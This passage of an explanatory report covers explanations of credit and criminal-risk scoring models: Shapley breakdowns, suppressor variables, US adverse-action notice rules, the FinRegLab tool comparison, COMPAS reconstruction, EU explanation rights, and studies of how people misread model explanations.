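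Rudin draws a harsher conclusion from the same loss of information, that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" somewhere. She defines an explanation as a separate model that replicates most of a black box's behavior. A completely faithful explanation, she argues, would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

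The argument has a small gap, because a second model can match every score without performing the original computation. For example, 3·D always gives the same result as 3·D + 100·Q − 100·Q, but in fewer steps. Her practical conclusion still follows, since the lender could use 3·D instead.

The argument doesn't apply to correct statements about part of a model. For example, "A delinquency adds 3 points, whatever else is in the file" is true for every applicant, even though it can't replace the lender's model. Users may also be able to trust explanations despite the 90% figure if they can learn which cases fall in the other 10%, as Jacovi and Goldberg hope. But if they can't, Rudin is right that a high average offers little reassurance to a person in that 10%.

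Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules, and disputes that they are usually less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the features are meaningful. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and led to larger improvements. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal to ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless someone proves that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. It predicts that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this condition.

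In the results described earlier, a readable model did almost as well as the best alternative on the heart-attack survey, but Eshbaugh's neural network clearly outperformed a linear model at predicting insurance costs. A linear model is only one kind of readable model, so the second result doesn't refute Rudin. Still, a lender would have to check on its own data how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model.

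Rudin also proposes calling most explanations of black boxes "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they show how predictions vary with the features. Such a summary is close to what the behavioral position means by a faithful explanation, so part of that dispute is about what to call an "explanation".

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a neural network mechanism that weights parts of the input differently. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. The objection is strongest when the readable part is a small piece of a large network, and weaker for a points table, where the table is the whole computation. Even then, a reader who can see every step may draw the wrong conclusion about the people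 the model scores.

### The world the model was trained on

People often read a breakdown as information about the world, such as what causes illness or default. The world is then a third thing the breakdown is taken to describe, alongside the model's outputs and its steps.

In a simple example, a model infers a patient's condition *y* from blood pressure. Measured pressure is *x*₁ = *y* + *n*, where *n* is the effect of age. The model also receives *x*₂ = *n* and returns *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *y*. The variables *y* and *n* are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

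Someone who knows only *x*₂ has to guess *y* and is right 50% of the time. Knowing only *x*₁ raises this to 75%, because *x*₁ determines *y* when it is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0. Knowing both always gives the right answer. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes such a variable as independent of the target on its own but dependent on it once another feature is known.

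The Shapley breakdowns for two patients with *y* = +1 show what happens to the credit.

| *n* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score | Credit to *x*₁ and *x*₂, independent draws | Credit to *x*₁ and *x*₂, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

For the second patient, independent draws give all the credit to *x*₂, which carries no information about the condition by itself. This describes the model correctly, because *x*₁ is at its average of 0 and *x*₂ moves the score from 0 to 1. Conditional draws, which some researchers call true to the data, still give *x*₂ half the credit.

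Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue from a nearly identical example that current methods don't do what people want from them. They propose that a method should assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the target. Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance all violate this condition. Tests that remove features don't expose the problem, because a model without *x*₂ is less accurate, so a method that assigns importance to *x*₂ passes.

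Readable models have the same problem. The formula *x*₁ − *x*₂ is simple, yet its weights of 1 and −1 might convince a doctor that age affects the condition. Haufe and colleagues also consider a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected characteristic. The weight might mean that the model exploits the characteristic, or that it removes the characteristic's influence from another feature. In the blood-pressure example, subtracting *x*₂ makes the score independent of age.

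Their requirement doesn't suit every purpose. They mention a developer who wants to delete the inputs a model doesn't use. This developer must keep *x*₂, but a method that met the requirement would give it no importance. Pattern, one of the methods they favor, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the example, it gives *x*₁ a positive value and *x*₂ a value of 0, which correctly reflects their association with the condition but would mislead the developer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* calls it hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice and expects this to vary by field.

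Another mistake is to assume that changing an important feature will change the outcome. A loan applicant who waits until old inquiries drop off their credit report may get a better score. But whether the applicant is then more likely to repay depends on why inquiries predict default, which a breakdown of the score does not show.

Murdoch and colleagues advise researchers to maximize both the model's accuracy about the data and the interpretation's accuracy about the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfection on both counts would not justify a conclusion about how the world works. They develop the argument through three cases:

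1. **A shortcut that fails elsewhere.** DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heatmaps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on markers that label the left or right side of the body. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.
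2. **A shortcut that works everywhere anyone can test.** If the way patients are positioned always goes with the diagnosis, a model that reads positioning and a model that reads disease give the same predictions. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but someone has to arrange that case or know where to look for it.
3. **A perfect model.** Two models match the world on every input, but only one of them works as the world does. A correct explanation of either one meets the same standards, so the standards can't identify which model has the right structure.

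The third case extends the argument about the two loan programs to the world. Its conclusion is narrow, since Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model justifies trust in its predictions, and that explanations can suggest hypotheses when other evidence makes them worth testing. They also observe that careful scientists already look for such evidence before publishing a claim about a mechanism.

They defend the conclusion by arguing that evidence can't justify a belief if it would be just as good were the belief false. A correct explanation could make a structural claim more probable if training tends to find the world's real structure, but whether it does for a given problem is itself a fact about the world, which neither the model's accuracy nor the explanation's can establish. Oh and Jin apply the same argument to researchers who build causal assumptions into a model before training. An explanation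 of such a model may describe the world correctly, but the causal structure it reports is the one the researchers assumed.

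## Breakdowns of credit and criminal-risk scores in practice

A person refused credit in the United States rarely sees a numerical breakdown. The lender sends a notice that names a few reasons, such as "length of residence", which it may have selected using a breakdown. The law governs the notice's contents but leaves much of the selection to the lender.

### What a US denial notice must contain

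Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, obliges a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several conditions:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- A lender that relies on a credit scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and may not omit one that was a principal reason.
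- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help.

The second condition requires more than fidelity on real cases, because it excludes any feature that the program never reads, however closely that feature tracks the scores. Conditional draws can give credit to such a feature, as they did to body mass index in the health-survey experiment by Chen and colleagues. But under the third condition, the lender does not have to describe the program's steps, so the two loan programs could lawfully produce the same notice even though one multiplies and the other takes points back.

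The interpretation allows various methods of choosing the reasons and gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The choice of group can change the order of the reasons, because a problem counts for less when it is common in the comparison group. Suppose a points table adds 3 points of risk for a delinquency and 2.5 for many inquiries, and an applicant has both problems. If half of each group has many inquiries, the applicant is 1.25 points worse than either average on inquiries. If 10% of those who only just passed have a delinquency, the applicant is 2.7 points worse than that group's average on delinquency, so delinquency comes first. If 60% of all applicants have a delinquency, the gap from the overall average is only 1.2 points, so inquiries come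 first.

Both example methods require each factor to have its own score. The joint penalty 4·H·U doesn't give short history (H) and high utilization (U) separate scores, so the lender has to divide the 4 points between them before comparing any scores.

A breakdown of the score can also omit the reason for a refusal. If a lender automatically turns down anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must list the bankruptcy in its notice, even if the scoring model gave it little weight. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and up to four factors that lowered that score, or up to five if inquiries are among them. The lender must still give the reasons for its own decision, so an applicant may receive two different lists.

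There is now less federal guidance on complex models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed, according to Shanklin and colleagues, that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms. The agency's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both on May 12, 2025.

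On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that changed other parts of Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, regardless of the lender's intent. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs. It took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice requirements in place. A lender that uses a neural network therefore still owes applicants accurate reasons.

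### From an approved reference to a list of reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to find those reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The application shows commercial interest, though it does not establish that the bank uses the procedure for its notices. The steps are:

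1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor.
3. Take the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference, and divide it among the factors by Shapley value.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

They illustrate it with simulated data on 50,000 credit card customers and ten features. Their model is a neural network constrained on six of the features so that, for example, more late payments can never lower the predicted risk. They recommend such constraints for credit models in general. The constraint did not reduce accuracy here. The network gave a defaulter a higher score than a non-defaulter in 79.7% of test pairs, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained network.

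A constraint of this kind also makes a breakdown more informative. When two problems each have a Shapley value of 2, it rules out any penalty under which correcting a problem raises the risk. It still allows both the joint penalty and the either-or penalty, so the applicant cannot tell whether correcting one problem would remove all 4 points or none.

In the illustration, applicants are refused if their predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 85.8%, with several overdue accounts and a fairly short credit history. The table compares the contributions before and after grouping.

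| Factor | Sum of the separate features' contributions | Contribution of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (three features) | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Age of credit history (one feature) | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances (two features) | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilization (two features) | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Inquiries (two features) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.91 | 5.91 |

Without grouping, measures of late payment rank first, second and fourth, so a notice with four reasons would list much the same problem three times. Grouping them leaves room for other reasons. It also changes the calculation, because the lender no longer averages over profiles in which only some of the late-payment figures have switched. The entry for credit history rises by 0.22 even though that feature is alone in its group.

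*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) states the general rule that a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values. It also points out that a large contribution from a group of revolving-credit features does not show whether the problem is high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, though the notice has to be specific enough to be useful.

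### How far the reference is from approval

Nair and colleagues discuss several reference profiles. Common practice is to use very favorable values for every feature, although they think a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the approved profile closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest changes that lead to approval. A variant counts only changes in features the applicant can influence. The closest profile differs from person to person, which makes the method harder to explain to customers, and which profile is closest depends on an estimated model.

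The reference in the illustration has each feature at its 75th percentile and a 1.6% probability of default. The choice of reference matters for a second applicant, whose 29.4% probability was just above the 25% limit for approval. The breakdown divides the gap of 3.24 in log-odds between this applicant and the reference, attributing 1.93 to the age of the credit history and 1.01 to inquiries in the past year. But the applicant missed approval by only 0.22, with log-odds of −0.88 against a limit of −1.10.

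The breakdown thus explains a gap about fifteen times as large as the one that led to the refusal. It correctly describes how this applicant differs from an excellent customer. The model showed little interaction between inquiries and other features, so having no recent inquiries would probably have been enough for approval, yet the notice would list inquiries second.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference near the approval limit fits a denial notice better. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the regulation's example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score as the reference.

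How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In the running example, a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries, although correcting H or U alone would lower the score most. Shanklin and colleagues see a case for this result, since dividing the joint 4 points avoids counting them twice. They also see a case against it, because the notice is meant to teach applicants where they fell short and help them find errors in their records. Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would serve those purposes here, but under the either-or penalty it would assign zero to both H and U.

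Putting H and U in one group would solve the problem for this applicant, because the group would receive 4 points and rank first. But the procedure groups correlated features, and features can interact without being correlated. In the simulated data, the two interacting pairs were two measures of utilization and two of debt. The features in each pair shared a subject, so the illustration did not test the harder case of interacting features with no such connection.

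### Testing explanation tools on lending models

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether commercial and free tools find the right reasons. Working with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research center, they used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train two simple models (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two complex ones with hundreds of features (a neural network and a set of boosted trees). They then sampled 3,000 credit card applicants to whom the boosted trees gave a default probability above 10%, which they treated as a refusal.

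Five companies and four free tools each named four features behind each refusal. Four of the nine sets came from SHAP, sorted so that the features that raised the applicant's risk most came first. Two came from SHAP sorted by size alone, which can name a feature that helped the applicant. The other three came from LIME. No answer key existed, so the researchers checked the features in two ways:

- **Similar applicants:** they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse this person too.
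- **Changed features:** they moved the four features in a favorable direction where possible and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell.

They ran both tests on randomly chosen features for comparison. The SHAP rows below cover only the four sets sorted by how much each feature raised the risk.

| Model | Source of the four features | Similar applicants the model would accept | Change in default probability, in points | Refused applicants who would now pass |
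|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models | Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Random choice | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better. The four SHAP sets also did better than the features most closely correlated with those in the sets. Sorting mattered too. Across all six SHAP sets, 9% of similar applicants were accepted, more than twice the share for the four in the table. A lender could therefore lose much of the benefit of a good method through a small programming choice.

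The two tests disagree on logistic regression, with SHAP doing better on similar applicants and LIME doing better on changed features. The criteria for judging a breakdown disagreed in much the same way in the loan example. A feature with little weight in the model can also pass the first test if it is correlated with a feature that has more weight, since someone who matches the applicant on one measure of debt probably resembles the applicant on other measures too. The second test is closer to Regulation B's requirement to give the factors actually scored.

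Tools that performed well individually still produced different reasons. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two of the four better SHAP sets shared an average of 1.8 of their four features. The overlap rose to about 2.3 when Blattner and colleagues merged the features into broader categories based on their descriptions. Two LIME sets shared only 0.3 features. An applicant could therefore receive clearly different notices from two lenders that used the same model with different tools.

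In a further task, companies suggested changes meant to get each applicant approved within a year. The suggestions for logistic regression averaged 8 changes per person and would have secured approval for 80% of applicants, while those for the complex neural network averaged 137 changes and would have worked for 27%. Many of the proposed changes were larger than any the researchers had observed over twelve months. For about a third of applicants, the features a company suggested changing included none of the four it had given as reasons for the refusal. A list of features chosen to explain a refusal may therefore be poor advice on how to get approved, and vice versa.

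The study gives good evidence that some tools find features that matter to a model's outputs and that others barely find any. It does not test how the models compute their scores. Blattner and colleagues also could not see how a real notice would word the features, because the data provider had masked some of the descriptions. Lenders translate each feature into a standard phrase, which loses more information for a model with hundreds of features than for one with ten.

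### COMPAS and the danger of explaining an imitation

A lender can query its own model, but outsiders who study COMPAS have had to work from existing scores. COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and the company behind it treats the formula as a trade secret. The formula uses criminal records and a questionnaire that does not ask about race.

For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The journalists' regression on the scores indicated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score than white defendants of the same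 age group and sex with similar criminal histories and later offending.

The first result compares scores with later outcomes, so it holds whatever formula produced the scores. The second comes from a model that imitates COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object that such a model need not use the same features as COMPAS, and that ProPublica made mistaken assumptions about age in its analysis.

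A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a secret formula uses only age and gives 6 points at age 20, 1 point at 30 and none at 40. The defendants in one group are all 20 or 40, and those in another group are all 30. An analyst who assumes that risk falls in a straight line with age could fit this formula:

imitation = 10 − 0.3 × age + 2 if the person is in the first group

It gives 6, 0 and 1, matching every defendant's score exactly, but it adds 2 points for belonging to a group that the secret formula ignores. Only the score of someone who is not in the data, such as a 20-year-old in the second group, would reveal the mistake, and the analyst cannot submit such a person.

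Rudin, Wang and Coker found that the lowest COMPAS score at each age follows a curve, although the company says the score depends linearly on age. After subtracting their estimate of that curve, they did not need race, in addition to age and criminal history, to explain the remainder. They conclude that COMPAS does not *necessarily* depend on race except through age and criminal history. The word "necessarily" is appropriate because their reconstruction is also an imitation of COMPAS, and they lacked many of the questionnaire answers. They also show that a model based on age alone would be about as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure of error rates, so one cannot tell from unequal error rates which features a score uses.

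The weights in COMPAS, the shape of its age curve and the role of most questionnaire answers remain unknown, and breakdowns cannot reveal them. The six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared on criminal defendants explained a neural network trained to predict COMPAS ratings, so even a perfect breakdown would have described that network rather than COMPAS. The secrecy also directly harms defendants, who have little chance of noticing a data error when they cannot see how the score uses each answer. Rudin, Wang and Coker found people with long criminal histories and low scores, which suggests that such errors occur.

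### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law requires more than a list of factors. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She sought an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

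The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case on February 27, 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, entitles the person to an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data to produce a result such as a credit profile. According to a summary by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the person must also be able to see which of their data the decision used.

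"Actually applied" refers to the procedure as well as its outputs, so a surrogate that matched the scores by a different procedure would not meet that wording. But the Court did not ask for every step. It held that disclosing an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It also said that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough, and that information is about outputs.

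The judgment therefore combines the two standards, because the obligation concerns the procedure but information about outputs can help to meet it. Telling the loan applicant that "a short history and high utilization together add 4 points, and correcting either one removes them" would describe both the principle and the effect of a change, whereas Shapley entries of 2 and 2 would describe neither. The Court left the choice of explanation to be decided case by case, so this reading is open to argument. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

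Under a related right in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organization that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring of individuals and some tools for predicting offending. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

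The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for those on this list. Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on those rules to determine which systems count as high-risk. Whether a loan applicant can invoke it therefore depends on whether the classification has taken effect, while the GDPR right already applies.

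### What readers make of a breakdown

Even an accurate explanation can mislead a reader who misunderstands what it shows. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Data scientists build models for a living, so loan officers and judges are unlikely to do better without training.

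Making a model simple does not reliably help the people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's inner workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

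Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI system. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the AI's answers when they made those answers much easier to check. People can check a path through a maze by following it, but someone who reads that delinquency contributed 3 points has nothing to compare that number with unless they can also query the model.

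None of these studies tested denial notices, which usually contain a few phrases and no numbers. An applicant who reads "delinquency, inquiries" has to guess whether correcting one of them would change the decision, and the regulation does not require the lender to say.

### Who chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this ambiguity favors whoever provides the explanation. A refused applicant may want grounds to challenge the decision, while the lender wants it to stand. When several explanations are defensible, the lender can pick the one that suits it, and Shanklin and colleagues raise the concern that the result may be difficult to contest.

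In the loan example, high utilization received anything from 0 to 4 points, depending on the method and the order of switching. An applicant given the 0 cannot show that it is false, only that a different method or order would have produced a different number. A developer acting in bad faith can also build a model whose breakdown looks harmless even though the model relies on something it should not.

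Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting the law's transparency goals when interests conflict. The ambiguity alone does not require so strong a conclusion, because a regulator could fix the reference, the grouping and the treatment of joint effects in advance, which would stop a lender from choosing them case by case. An auditor with access to the model could then recompute the breakdown and run tests like those of Blattner and colleagues. Regulation B, however, accepts any of several methods, and the applicant who receives the notice normally cannot see which one the lender used.
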